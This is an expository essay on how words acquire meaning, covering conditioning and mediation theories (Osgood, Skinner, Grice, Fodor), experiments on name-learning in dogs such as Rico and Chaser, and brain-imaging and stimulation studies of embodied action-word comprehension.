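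Osgood's theory could explain Razran's result. Razran's participants had heard both "urn" and "vase" around similar containers, so both words evoked a similar r_m. The training then attached salivation to the s_m that the two words share. If so, the understanding that the training relied on would itself be the result of earlier conditioning. The theory also fits the brain activity in people who read "kick", which looks much like a faint fraction of kicking.

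Osgood measured meaning by asking people to rate words on scales such as good to bad. Three factors accounted for much of the variation in the ratings: how good or bad, how powerful and how active the thing seems. These ratings capture the feel of a word better than what it refers to. For example, "tiger" and "avalanche" might both be rated bad, powerful and active.

The experiments on spoiled food also create a problem for Osgood's theory, because the step from "spider" to r_m is still a direct link from a cue to a response. Suppose the child grows fond of a spider at school but doesn't hear the word "spider" during that time. On Osgood's theory, the word should still frighten the child the next time someone says it, because nothing has changed that link. But in Holland and Rescorla's rats, the response to the tone weakened after the food was spoiled.

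Osgood's later model can avoid this problem. Cüceloğlu, in *A Review of Current Theories Concerning Human Communication*, explains that Osgood added a level at which events in the nervous system evoke or predict one another if they have often occurred together. At this level, the word "spider" could evoke the look of a spider, which could then evoke whatever the child now feels about spiders. But this puts a representation of the spider between the word and the response, so the response no longer gives the word its meaning.

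### Grice on signs and speakers

The British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two senses of "mean" in his article *Meaning* (1957). Spots that mean measles have *natural meaning*. If the patient turns out to have something else, the spots never meant measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives smoke and fire as another example. Words have *non-natural meaning*, as do three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full. The rings still mean this if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats.

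A conditioned cue fits neither sense comfortably. A dog may salivate at a metronome when no food is coming, whereas spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. But nobody is using the metronome to tell the dog anything. For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce, for example, a belief, and intends this to happen partly because the hearer recognises that intention. He gave the example of showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else, or drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph may convince the man whatever he thinks it is there for, but the drawing is evidence only if he takes the person who drew it to be telling him something.

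A conditioned word works more like the photograph, since it has its effect regardless of what the hearer thinks the speaker intends. The objection also applies to Osgood's internal responses, because r_m would follow just as automatically. But Grice was analysing what speakers mean, and people also understand words that nobody is using to tell them anything, as the person reading "kick" in the scanner does. A conditioning theorist could claim to explain her understanding of the word and leave communication to another theory. Grice hoped to explain what words mean through what speakers mean by them, but a conditioning theorist doesn't have to accept that order of explanation.

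### Chomsky on Skinner

Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) explained speech without internal responses or speakers' intentions. Skinner treated speech as action that other people reward, so his theory was not Pavlovian. A thirsty child who says "water" is given some, and a child who says "dog" when a dog is present gets approval. Skinner looked for the meaning of an utterance in the circumstances that control it.

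In a 1959 review of the book, the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked this notion of control. Skinner had suggested that someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch". Chomsky replied that the person might equally say that it clashes with the wallpaper, hangs too low, or reminds them of last summer's camping trip. Skinner could trace each remark to a different property of the painting, but he would know which property to choose only after hearing the remark, so he could not predict what the person would say. Chomsky also noted that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" though he had never encountered the man or the city.

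The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale defended Skinner against this criticism in 1970, arguing that Skinner was proposing a hypothesis about what controls speech, which experiments could test. This fairly describes Skinner's intentions, but such a test needs some way to identify the controlling property in advance.

These two objections work best against theories of overt responses. Osgood didn't have to predict that anyone would say "Dutch", since a word can evoke its r_m in a person who says nothing. He could also explain "Moscow" through other words.

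Grammar is a problem for both kinds of theory. The American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer claimed in 1954 that a sentence is above all a conditioning device. Hearing "Tom is a thief" pairs "Tom" with "thief", and the reaction to thieves transfers to Tom. Cüceloğlu tests this with a longer sentence: Tom, whom you saw yesterday with his uncle Bruce Spencer, is a thief. Every English speaker takes Tom to be the thief, but "Bruce Spencer" is much nearer to "thief". Conditioning depends on closeness in time, so the reaction should transfer to the uncle. Making the reaction internal doesn't help, because it would still attach to the wrong man. Cüceloğlu suggests that Osgood's later model could store words and the relations between them, but concedes that the proposal lacks necessary details.

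### Fodor's dilemma and Osgood's reply

One of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's arguments against behaviourism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, was that successful theories in psychology and linguistics refer to mental states that nobody can define through overt behaviour. Osgood could agree, since r_m is an internal response, so Fodor (1965) argued against r_m directly in *Could meaning be an rm?*

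Fodor's argument, which Cüceloğlu quotes, is a dilemma. If one r_m belongs to the reactions to several different things, a word that evokes it does not refer to any one of them in particular. To fix what the word refers to, each r_m would have to match exactly one observable response. But then Osgood has only inserted an unobserved link between word and response, and Fodor held that this adds nothing to what the theory explains.

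Osgood replied in 1966 that the extra link adds something, because learning what a word means is independent of learning what to do about it. The number of links needed gives him some support, and Fodor was too quick to assume that an unobserved link does nothing. Linking five synonyms directly to four suitable actions would take 5 × 4 = 20 links. If all five words lead to a shared r_m, and all four actions start from it, it takes only 5 + 4 = 9. A person who learned a new action for one of the words should also be ready to perform it in response to the other four without further training. Razran's participants showed something similar when they salivated at "vase".

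The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. "Spider" and "scorpion" may evoke much the same faint fright, but they refer to different animals. Fodor also pointed out that people ask what "thief" means but not what "Tom" means, and that Osgood's theory treats both words the same way. Osgood accepted this criticism and called denotative meaning, roughly what a word picks out, "a gaping hole in our account". Cüceloğlu thought that neither side, arguing mostly from logic, had produced enough evidence to settle the dispute. But more experiments on faint reactions would not have explained denotative meaning. r_m could distinguish spiders from scorpions only if it had internal differences that corresponded to the differences between the animals. It would then function as a representation, even if it had begun as part of a flinch.

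## Dogs that learn names for objects

Osgood's faint reactions could not distinguish a spider from a scorpion. A dog that hears "lamb" and fetches a toy lamb from a room that also contains a toy lion has made such a distinction. But it could fetch the lamb without knowing that "lamb" is the toy's name. The owner may have glanced at the lamb. If the lamb is new, the dog may just like new toys. The dog might also treat "lamb" as a command, like "sit", for a trick that happens to involve the lamb. Or the sound may bring the lamb to mind, as Holland's tone apparently brought food to mind in his rats.

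| Explanation of a correct fetch | What an experimenter can do about it |
|---|---|
| The owner gives the answer away | Keep people out of the dog's sight while it chooses |
| The dog picks whatever is new | Ask for familiar toys as well, and later make the dog choose between two equally new toys |
| The word is a command for one trained action | Combine the name with several commands |
| The dog associates the sound with the object | No single control rules this out. It helps to test whether the dog extends the name to new things, or learns it when the word and the object do not occur together |

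Dogs surely learn names partly by association, since people also have to learn which sounds go with which things. The dispute is over whether any dog has more than an association.

### Rico

Rico was a Border collie who lived as a family pet. According to his owners, he knew the names of over 200 objects, mostly children's toys and balls. To test this, Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, divided 200 of the objects into 20 sets of ten. The experimenter laid out one set in a room and then joined Rico and his owner in another room. The owner asked for two of the ten objects, one after the other, and Rico could not see anyone while he searched. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, whereas a dog choosing at random would have managed about four. This makes a "Clever Hans" effect very unlikely. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic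 but was responding to subtle cues from people.)

Kaminski and colleagues also placed one new toy among seven familiar ones. The owner first asked for a familiar toy, then used a word Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new toy in seven of ten sessions. Four weeks later, he had to find one of these toys among four familiar toys and four he had never seen, and he succeeded in three of six attempts. When they repeated the experiment with a delay of only ten minutes, he succeeded in four of six. Kaminski and colleagues called this *fast mapping*, the term for children's ability to form a rough idea of a word's meaning after hearing it once.

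### Bloom's criteria for a word

The psychologist Paul Bloom, who studies how children learn words, was impressed by Rico but doubted that his words referred to anything. A child who knows "sock" can ask for a sock, point one out, or remark that one is missing. Rico might have understood only "fetch the sock". Bloom's questions about Rico amount to a set of criteria for knowing a word:

- The dog can learn a name outside a fetching game, when someone just shows it a thing and names it.
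- It can learn names for things that it can't fetch.
- It understands the name whoever says it.
- It can show that it knows the name in some way other than fetching, or obey an instruction *not* to fetch the thing.
- It can apply a name to a category, such as socks, as well as to an individual object.

Kaminski and colleagues offered only anecdotes on the fourth point. Rico would reportedly put a named object in a box or take it to a particular person.

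A Yorkshire terrier called Bailey met the criterion about speakers, since she did not depend on the sound of one person's voice. In *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier*, Griebel and Oller (2012) tested her on 117 toys when she was 12 years old, and she brought the right toy for her owner on 21 of 24 trials. The two researchers then made the requests themselves, and she chose correctly from sets of five toys on 13 of 16 trials, even though their accents were very different from the owner's and they had never given her a command before.

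### Chaser

The report on Rico led the psychologists John Pilley and Alliston Reid to train a Border collie puppy called Chaser. In *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents* (2010), Pilley and Reid describe training her for four to five hours a day over three years. A trainer held up a toy, told Chaser its name, hid it and asked her to find it, repeating the name 20 to 40 times in a session. Pilley and Reid counted a name as learned once Chaser had picked the right toy from a group of eight, eight times in a row. The probability of doing so by guessing is (1/8)⁸, or about 6 in 100 million. She reached this standard for 1,022 names. She also learned names for people, animals and places, which she could go to but not fetch.

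In 145 tests with the trainer in a different room, Chaser never got fewer than 18 of 20 objects right.

Pilley and Reid then tested whether Chaser treated a toy's name as just a command to fetch it. They combined the names of three toys, "Lamb", "Lips" and "ABC", with the commands "take", "paw" and "nose", in pairings she had never heard. The experimenter knelt behind a cloth barrier and made 14 requests, which covered all nine combinations. Three people watched a video without sound and recorded what Chaser did to which toy. By their judgement, she was right every time.

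Pilley and Reid calculated the probability of this happening by chance as (1/9)¹⁴, or about 4 in 100 trillion. But Chaser already knew the commands, so a fairer figure for the names is the chance of picking the right one of three toys 14 times, (1/3)¹⁴, which is still only about 2 in 10 million.

Pilley and Reid concluded that Chaser's names refer to objects, regardless of what she is told to do with them. Their experiment shows that "lamb" doesn't mean "fetch the lamb" to her, since she could also paw it on command. But "lamb" could still mean "go to the lamb". If "lamb" sends her to the lamb and "paw" makes her paw whatever is in front of her, two trained actions in a row would produce all the right responses. Telling her not to touch the lamb would be a better test. So would asking her to carry one named object to another, because she would have to treat the two names differently.

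Chaser also learned the category words "toy", "ball" and "Frisbee". In each test she had to fetch the eight members of a category from a mix of 16 objects, and she made no mistakes. The chance of picking the right eight at random is 1 in 12,870. For "toy" and "ball", none of the test objects had appeared in her training on the category.

However, all eight requests in a test used the same word, so after one correct choice Chaser could have kept bringing things of the same kind. Pilley and Reid suggest that in the "toy" test she grouped toys by their function, as things she was allowed to play with. But she had handled every toy and had never had access to the other objects, so she may have been bringing what was familiar.

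A dog that extends a name to new objects may not extend it as a person would. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* describes a Border collie that learned made-up names for new objects. After brief experience with an object, the dog applied its name to others of a similar size, and after longer experience, to others with a similar texture. People mostly extend names by shape. A dog that applies "ball" to anything of roughly the right size could agree with its owner about every ball in the house and still mean something different by the word.

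### Learning a name by elimination

Chaser also did Rico's task with new toys. To check that she had no general preference for new things, Pilley and Reid first asked for familiar toys with two new ones nearby, and she always ignored the new ones. When they used an unfamiliar word, she brought the new toy in all eight tests, although she needed some encouragement in the first two. In memory tests, she picked out the new toy eight times out of eight immediately afterwards, five out of eight after ten minutes, and only once out of eight a day later.

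A dog might choose the new toy without working out that the new word must be its name. Markman and Abelev (2004), in *Word learning in dogs?*, questioned whether Rico was reasoning by exclusion and considered a learned rule of thumb as one alternative.

Griebel and Oller identified another problem with the memory test. Suppose a dog has just fetched a new toy at the word "dax". In the memory test, it hears "dax" again and must pick out that toy from among four familiar toys and four it has never seen. The dog can rule out the familiar toys because it knows other names for them. It has seen only one of the remaining five before, so it can choose correctly without remembering that this toy is called "dax".

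Bailey's results suggest that this can happen. She disliked the elimination task at first, barked a lot, and got only two of ten right. Her owner then introduced two new toys, Triceratops and Dora the Explorer, by naming them in play. After that, Bailey chose correctly in 8 of 11 elimination tests and 6 of 10 memory tests. But when she had to choose between Triceratops and Dora, she was right only 16 times out of 40, which is no better than guessing. After several more weeks of play, she learned the difference and got 15 of the last 20 right.

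Griebel and Oller say Bailey's failure shows that Rico's results were not sufficient evidence of fast mapping, but doesn't prove that Rico failed to learn the names. They also cite an experiment in which fewer than half of the two- to four-year-olds tested passed a similar test on every trial, so this weakness is not unique to dogs.

Dogs can learn names quickly during play. In *Rapid learning of object names in dogs*, Fugazza, Andics and colleagues (2021) gave two experienced dogs four exposures to each new name. The dogs learned the names when their owners used them in play, but not when they had to find the toys by elimination. This is a problem for the claim that Rico reasoned out what a word must mean, but it is quite good evidence that a dog doesn't always need hundreds of repetitions.

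### Why so few dogs?

Rico, Chaser and Bailey are unusual dogs, which researchers call *gifted word learners*. Most early studies included only one or two such dogs. For *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2023) gathered a sample of 41 with the help of owners who tested their dogs at home.

In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names* (2021), Dror, Miklósi and colleagues describe six dogs gifted at learning object names. Their owners taught them the names of 6 new toys in one week and 12 in another. The dogs typically learned the names and still remembered them when the researchers tested them one and two months later.

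Training does not seem to turn ordinary dogs into gifted word learners. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, only seven dogs learned object names, and six of them already knew some before the experiment began. All seven were Border collies, but so were 18 inexperienced dogs that showed no sign of learning, so the breed may help but is not enough by itself.

Dogs may have difficulty learning names partly because of how they hear words. Magyari, Huszár and colleagues (2020), in *Event-related potentials reveal limited readiness to access phonetic details*, played 17 dogs familiar instructions and nonsense words, some of which sounded similar to the instructions. Recordings of the dogs' brain activity suggested that dogs make limited use of the finer details of speech sounds. This could make it hard to learn many words, but it would not explain why a dog fails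 to learn two names as different as "ball" and "Frisbee".

Alternatively, ordinary dogs may know more names than they show. A dog may understand "ball" but prefer to bring the rope. Boros, Magyari and colleagues (2023), in *ERP evidence for object label understanding in family dogs*, note that typical pet dogs match names to objects only at chance level, even after extensive training. They suggest that brain recordings might reveal knowledge that the dogs' behaviour doesn't.

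### Showing a dog the wrong toy

The *N400* is a brain wave that occurs in people about 400 milliseconds after a word or object, and it is larger when the meaning does not fit. "Giraffe" at the end of "She stirred her coffee with a giraffe" produces a larger N400 than "spoon". An object that doesn't match the word before it has a similar effect, even in infants who can't speak yet. Measuring the N400 doesn't require anyone to answer or fetch anything, so the method also suits dogs.

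Boros, Magyari and colleagues (2024), in *Neural evidence for referential understanding of object words in dogs*, used this method with pet dogs. Popular Science's *New evidence suggests dogs may 'picture' objects in their minds* describes the procedure:

1. The dog hears a recording of its owner's voice, such as "Fido, look, the ball".
2. The window between the dog and its owner turns opaque for a short time.
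3. The window clears, and the owner is holding up either the ball or a different familiar object.
4. Electrodes on the dog's head record its brain's response to the object.

A reliable difference between the dog's responses to matching and mismatching toys means that the dog has connected the word with a particular toy. If the word had no effect, the dog should respond to the ball in the same way whichever word came before it. If the dog learned from the word only that *some* toy was coming, every toy would fit the word equally well. The natural explanation is that "ball" makes the dog expect the ball, so a rope is unexpected.

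The researchers analysed recordings from 18 of the 27 dogs that started the experiment, excluding the others mainly because they would not sit still enough. At an electrode near the front of the head, the response to a mismatching object differed from the response to a matching one between 206 and 606 milliseconds after the object appeared. The difference was larger for words that the owners thought their dogs knew better, but it did not depend on how many object words a dog knew.

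Marianna Boros told reporters that 14 of the 18 dogs showed the effect, according to the Taipei Times (2024). If showing the effect means showing a difference in the expected direction, and each dog had an even chance of doing so, 14 or more dogs would show it about 1.5 per cent of the time.

In Eötvös Loránd University's *Your Dog Understands that Some Words 'Stand For' Objects, New Study Shows* (2024), Boros said that dogs "activate a memory of an object when they hear its name" and don't just associate the two because they have occurred close together. *Animal cognition* (2024), a commentary in the journal that published the study, also concluded that a word can evoke a mental representation of its object in dogs.

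But the effect could arise in the opposite direction. The dog sees the rope, which reminds it of the word "rope", and this clashes with the word "ball" that it has just heard. On this account, the dog had no memory of the ball in mind while the window was opaque. This explanation does require the dog to reverse a learned pairing, which animals often find difficult. The linguist Colin Phillips, interviewed by Popular Science, was not fully convinced that the delay proved the dogs were consulting a mental image or memory. It would help to check whether, before the window clears, hearing "ball" already produces brain activity similar to the response to seeing a ball.

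Boros also said that the ability seems to be generally present in dogs. The sample doesn't support such a broad claim, because the researchers selected dogs whose owners thought the dogs knew at least three object words. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about dogs that know none. Boros called the experiment "just the first" of its kind in animals other than people, and said that many more were needed. Amritha Mallikarjun, who studies dog cognition, thought that the brain wave might be unique to dogs, since their brains are so different from ours.

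### Would Pavlov have been surprised?

The psychologist Clive Wynne praised the method but did not think it demonstrated an understanding of meaning. He didn't think Pavlov would have been surprised by the results. Wynne has to spell out the word "walk" in front of his dog, but not in front of his wife. His example is very close to Langer's story about James. The dog takes "walk" as an announcement that a walk is about to happen, while his wife can hear it as a remark about walks.

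Conditioning could well produce the mismatch effect. The rats that could pull a chain for food or press a lever for sucrose evidently expected different things from different cues, and their brains might plausibly also respond differently to the wrong reward. A pet dog has often heard "ball" shortly before a ball appeared. The experiment used the word in the same way, so it can't distinguish a dog that knows what "ball" names from one that expects to see a ball.

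Even if Wynne is right that the effect is Pavlovian, Boros can be right in her more modest claim that the dog has the ball in mind. The best explanation of the experiments on rats is that a cue can evoke a representation of a particular food. Boros treats associating a word with an object and activating a memory of the object as alternatives, but the association may be what activates the memory.

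Fetching demands more of the dog than the brain test does. Chaser had to remember the request while she went into another room, then use it to choose among as many as 20 objects. An ordinary dog might expect a ball when it hears "ball" and still be unable to do this. The rats that lacked sodium seem similar, since they were drawn to a cue for salt before they could use what they knew to get some. If dogs are like this, the brain recordings and the failures at fetching are both good evidence about what ordinary dogs know.

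### "Pull" and "throw"

Phillips pointed out that the brain study used familiar objects, so it could not show whether the dogs took a word to cover a whole category. A 2025 experiment in *Current Biology* tested categories more directly. Gifted dogs learned the word "pull" for a group of toys used for tug and "throw" for a group of toys used for chasing. The toys in each group did not look alike. The owners then played with new toys in one of these two ways, without saying either word. When the owners later asked for a "pull" or a "throw", the dogs extended the words to the new toys.

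Neither similar looks nor a direct pairing of word and toy can explain this result. It is also better evidence than Chaser's "toy", because the dogs had played with the new toys from both categories. But the game could connect the word to the toy, since "pull" makes the dog think of tugging and so does a new toy it has played tug with. Rats make a somewhat similar connection in sensory preconditioning, where they link a tone with food through a light.

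So it is unclear whether "pull" names a kind of toy or a game. Children probably learn the word "chair" largely by sitting on chairs, so learning a category through its use is no reason to deny that a dog has one. But a person can also say that a chair is too fragile to sit on. The experiment gives no evidence that a dog could apply "pull" to a toy it must never play tug with.

### Overhearing a name

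Children can learn words from speech that is not addressed to them, and they don't need to see an object at the moment they hear its name. Pilley and Reid describe an experiment by the psychologist Dare Baldwin in which an adult looked into a container, whose contents the infant could not see, and said, "It's a modi." The adult immediately gave the infant a toy from a different container, and gave the infant the toy from the first container only after ten seconds. The infants still took "modi" to be the toy the adult had been looking at. If they had connected the word with the next thing they saw, they would have chosen the other toy.

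In *Do Domestic Dogs Learn Words Based on Humans' Referential Behaviour?*, Tempelmann, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014) ran three experiments modelled on ones with infants. They tested whether four dogs that already knew many words could connect a name with an object by following what people were doing. None of the dogs did so reliably in all the tests, although one had some success.

In January 2026, Shany Dror and others reported more positive results in *Science*. Gifted dogs watched their owners talk to another person about new toys, without addressing the dogs, and most of the dogs learned the toys' names. In another experiment, owners put each toy into an opaque container before naming it, so the dogs never saw a toy while hearing its name. Many of the dogs learned these names too.

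These results answer several of Bloom's doubts. The dogs did not learn the names in a fetching game, and the word was not a command when they first heard it, although they later showed what they had learned by fetching. An associative explanation may also account for how they learned the name of a hidden toy. Holland's rats apparently connected illness with an absent food because a tone had brought the food to mind. Similarly, a dog that has just watched a toy disappear into a container may still have the toy in mind when it hears the name, and connect the two. This does not explain why the dog connects the name with the toy rather than with the container or the person speaking. The dog could work that out by following the owner's attention, as the infants in Baldwin's experiment seem to have done when they learned what a "modi" was.

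## What activity in a brain region shows about meaning

The recordings from dogs came from electrodes on the outside of the head, which show only roughly where in the brain activity arises. In people, a scanner can locate activity much more precisely, so researchers can ask whether the region a word activates is related to its meaning.

The best-known evidence that activity in a brain region can reflect a word's meaning comes from an experiment with action words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". *Somatotopic representation of action words in human motor and premotor cortex* reports that 14 people read 50 words for each of three parts of the body, the face, arm and leg. The researchers compared the readers' brain activity during this task with their activity while looking at rows of hash marks. The readers did not know the purpose of the experiment and were told to keep still. The activity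 for leg words overlapped with the activity for moving a foot, and the activity for arm words overlapped with that for moving a finger. Face words activated an area next to the one for moving the tongue, without overlapping it. The researchers suggested that face words such as "bite" and "chew" involve the jaw more than the tongue. Consistent with this, eight people who rated the words gave face words 3.0 out of 7 for involvement of the tongue, while arm words got 5.2 for the hands and leg words 5.1 for the feet.

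All three kinds of word also activated a region low in the left temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The researchers thought this might reflect access to meaning that all the words had in common. The scans therefore fit either a shared system for meaning or one spread across the motor system.

### The embodied reading

According to embodied theories of meaning, activity in the leg area of the motor cortex is part of understanding "kick". In *Brain mechanisms linking language and action*, Pulvermüller (2005) asked two questions to which embodied theorists answer yes: whether action words activate the motor system specifically, quickly and automatically, and whether understanding those words relies on that activity.

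Hebbian learning would account for this, since a child often hears "kick" while kicking something. *Neurobiological mechanisms for language, symbols and concepts* (Pulvermüller, 2023) describes brain-like computer networks in which connections can also weaken when one cell is active and the other is not. After the word and the movement have occurred together many times, their cells become one circuit, and activity in any part of it tends to spread to the rest. If knowing the word consists of having this circuit in the brain, the motor activity is part of understanding the word and not a consequence of it. On this theory, "kick" also has a connection to kicking that does not go through other words.

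*Somatotopic representation of action words* went further and suggested that such connections may determine what a word refers to. A scan is weak evidence for this, because the leg area is active for stepping and stamping as well as kicking, and a person can refer to a kick in a 1930 football match that they had no part in.

Figurative language is a useful test of whether understanding action words depends on the brain's motor areas. People understand "John grasps the concept" although no hand closes on anything. According to *The role of embodied cognition in action language comprehension in L1 and L2*, embodied theorists think that motor activation comes in degrees and depends partly on how concrete the sentence is. That fits a theory in which movement contributes more to some meanings than to others, but fits less well with the claim that nobody can understand "grasp" without the brain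 area that controls the hand.

### Four routes from "kick" to the motor system

The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza wrote the most influential reply, *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis and a new proposal for grounding conceptual content* (2008). They accepted that action words activate the motor system and asked how the activity gets there. They set out four possibilities:

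1. The word activates the motor system directly, and no abstract concept of kicking is involved.
2. The word activates the motor system directly and, in parallel, activates an abstract concept.
3. The word activates the motor system directly, and this then leads to the abstract concept.
4. The word activates the abstract concept, and activity then spreads from the concept to the motor system.

"Abstract" here means that the concept isn't tied to any one sense or movement. A person would use the same representation of kicking when reading about a kick, seeing one or giving one.

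Activity in the leg area is compatible with all four explanations, but they differ in what should happen if the leg area stopped working. If the word sets off only motor activity, or if motor activity is the only way to reach the concept, the person should no longer understand "kick". If the word reaches the concept by another path, she should still understand it, though she might lose some sense of what kicking feels like.

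Mahon and Caramazza compared the motor activity to the salivation of Pavlov's dog. The dog recognises the bell by hearing it, and salivates because it has learned to associate the bell with food. The salivation is reliable and automatic, but that is not evidence that it helps the dog recognise the bell. Similarly, a reader's motor system might become active at the word "kick" during or after understanding, without contributing to it.

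The comparison with the dog works well against the inference that the motor system does the understanding because it is always active, but it is weaker as a model of the reader. Recognising a bell is most like recognising "kick" as a familiar string of letters, and no embodied theorist says that this requires the motor system. Understanding "kick" presumably corresponds to the dog's grasp of what the bell signals, and an embodied theorist could say that the dog's bodily preparation for food is part of this grasp. However, the rats that stopped responding to a tone once its food had made them ill seem to have had a representation of the food as well as a response to the tone. A reader could likewise have a representation of kicking as well as a motor response to the word.

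Mahon and Caramazza used the comparison to show that the evidence allows the reader's motor activity to be interpreted as just a conditioned response, and that ruling this out requires a different kind of evidence. They did not think this interpretation was correct.

### Patients who can name a hammer but not use it

Patients with *apraxia* have trouble with skilled movements although they are not paralysed. Some cannot show how to use a hammer but can name one when they see it. Mahon and Caramazza took this as evidence against the strong form of the embodied theory. On that theory, knowing what a hammer is consists in reactivating the movements for using one, so a patient who has lost the movements should have lost the concept too.

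The evidence is slightly less decisive than it looks. Apraxia often results from damage to the parietal lobe, which is behind the motor cortex, so much of the motor system may still be working. Naming a picture of a hammer also requires only part of what people know about hammers, so a patient might name it correctly but have subtler difficulties, such as trouble judging whether a hammer moves more like an axe or a saw.

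Damage to sensory and motor areas does affect language in some patients. *Theory of Mind and the brain substrates of direct and indirect communicative action understanding*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison of such patients with healthy people and with patients whose damage was elsewhere. It concludes that sensory and motor areas have a crucial role in understanding what speakers do with their words, such as making a promise. But understanding that someone has made a promise is different from knowing what "kick" means, and motor damage has generally had only small effects on knowledge of individual actions and objects.

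Mahon and Caramazza proposed an intermediate view called *grounding by interaction*. On this view, concepts are abstract at their core, but sensory and motor information fills them out when someone uses them. The core of HAMMER might include what hammers are for and what sort of thing they are. The sensory and motor information would include the swing of the arm and the jolt in the wrist. A patient with apraxia would keep the concept, but in a poorer form.

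This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it is difficult to distinguish from a moderate embodied theory on which movement supplies one part of a word's meaning. Both predict that motor damage will have some effect on understanding but will not abolish it. They differ mainly on whether the motor response to the word "hammer" is part of the concept HAMMER or merely accompanies it, and it isn't clear that an experiment could settle that. Caramazza and colleagues noted in a 2014 review that researchers still disagreed about whether the findings in favour of embodiment support its central claims or fit the older theories equally well.

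### Timing and magnetic stimulation

Pulvermüller's group acknowledged a weakness in the scans, which is that blood flow responds slowly. In *The time course of action and action-word comprehension in the human brain*, Hauk, Shtyrov and Pulvermüller (2008) explain that the signal peaks about 5 seconds after a word appears and takes about 20 seconds to return to normal. By then the reader has had time to understand "kick" and remember playing football.

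Electrical recordings are much faster. In one experiment, the responses to arm, face and leg words differed 210 to 230 milliseconds after the word appeared, and leg words produced the most activity near the top of the head, where the leg area is. In another, action words affected a reaching movement within 200 milliseconds. Since readers seem to understand a word within about a quarter of a second, Hauk and colleagues argued that the motor activity is too early to be something that follows understanding.

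This makes deliberate imagery an unlikely explanation. Activity could still spread automatically from an abstract concept to the leg area, because a signal can pass between brain regions in a few hundredths of a second. A reader could reach the concept at 180 milliseconds, and the leg area could be active by 220.

Pulvermüller's better evidence comes from an *intervention*, an experiment that changes the activity to see what it causes. In *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which makes current flow in the cortex below. In an experiment that Pulvermüller and others published in 2005, people saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a real word. They answered by moving their lips, so the response didn't involve their hands. The pulse reached the hand or leg area 150 milliseconds after the word appeared. People responded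 faster to arm words when it reached the hand area, and faster to leg words when it reached the leg area. Only stimulation of the left hemisphere had this effect. Hauk and colleagues concluded that the early motor activity is an essential part of the system for recognising action words.

The experiment shows that the state of the motor system can influence how people process action words, which would be unexpected on the strictly Pavlovian picture. If the leg area only received activity from the concept, as the salivary glands receive signals from the dog's brain, stimulating it should make no difference. But "essential" is too strong, because a pulse that makes people faster doesn't show that they would fail without the area. If activity can spread from the concept KICK to the leg area, it can plausibly spread back, and extra activity in the leg area could then help activate the concept.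 Mahon and Caramazza's view allows for this. The task also requires very little understanding of kicking, since people only have to decide that "kick" is a word and "kilk" is not.

Hauk and colleagues' electrical recordings do not fully match the stimulation results. In the recordings, arm words produced their distinctive response only in the right hemisphere, whereas stimulation had an effect only in the left.

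Later experiments on timing and task have mostly favoured the critics. Papeo, Vallesi and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing*, measured how excitable the hand area was while people read verbs, by stimulating it and recording the twitch in the hand. If the motor system takes part in understanding, action verbs should have affected the twitch at 170 or 350 milliseconds. They affected it only at 500, when people had probably finished retrieving the meaning, and the direction of the effect depended on whether people were judging the meaning or counting syllables. *The Body of Evidence*, a review of such research, calls the causal evidence for motor areas in meaning "surprisingly scarce". It points out that measuring a twitch gives only a correlation, even though the method uses stimulation, because the researcher uses the pulse to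 read the state of the motor system, not to find out what happens when that state changes. *Disrupting the brain to validate hypotheses on the neurobiology of language* makes the same point about the first experiment of this kind, in which both nouns and verbs for actions increased the twitch. The experimenters said that the activity might be spreading from a concept already retrieved.

A further problem is that motor activity speeds up the processing of action language in some of the experiments listed in *Flexibility in Language Action Interaction* and slows it down in others. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as the strength or timing of the stimulation. But if a theory can explain either result after the fact, each result supports it less.

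Solana and Santiago (2022), in *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension stand on solid ground?*, tested whether the published experiments, taken together, showed a real effect. They used a *p-curve*, which is the distribution of the significant p-values, those below 0.05. If an effect is real, many of these values should be 0.01 or less, and if there is no effect, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. They found 43 relevant studies, most of which had reported support for embodiment, and concluded that nobody could yet say with confidence that the effect was real.

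They also estimated that the studies had low *power*, the probability of detecting an effect that exists. If the average power were 30 per cent, only about 13 of 43 studies should find the effect, even if it is real. If most of them report it, some unsuccessful experiments have probably stayed unpublished. A year later, Solana and Santiago (2023) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method in a paper called *Worse than expected*. The motor system may still play a part in meaning, but the dozens of studies that followed the 2005 experiment can't be relied on to support it.

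Researchers are still testing the idea with scanners. In *Role of the left intraparietal sulcus in the comprehension of action intensity described in sentences* (September 2026), Shibata, Takahashi and colleagues had people grip with high or low force and, in a separate task, judge how intense the actions in sentences were. They looked for activity patterns common to both tasks in four regions, including the motor cortex. Their title attributes a role in understanding action intensity to the left intraparietal sulcus, which also responds to quantity and size in general. If a strong grip and a sentence about a strong action produce a common pattern there, that pattern might reflect the idea of "a lot" more than the feel of gripping.

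### Maps of words across the cortex

In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016), Alexander Huth and others looked for activity related to meaning across the whole cortex. Seven people listened to more than two hours of stories in a scanner. The researchers described each word by 985 numbers, which reflected how often it occurred near each of 985 common words in a large collection of text. For each small patch of cortex, they fitted a model that predicted activity from the numbers for the words being heard, then tested it on a story they had set aside. Patches in many parts of both hemispheres responded to groups of related words, such as words for numbers, places or social relations. The arrangement was similar across listeners.

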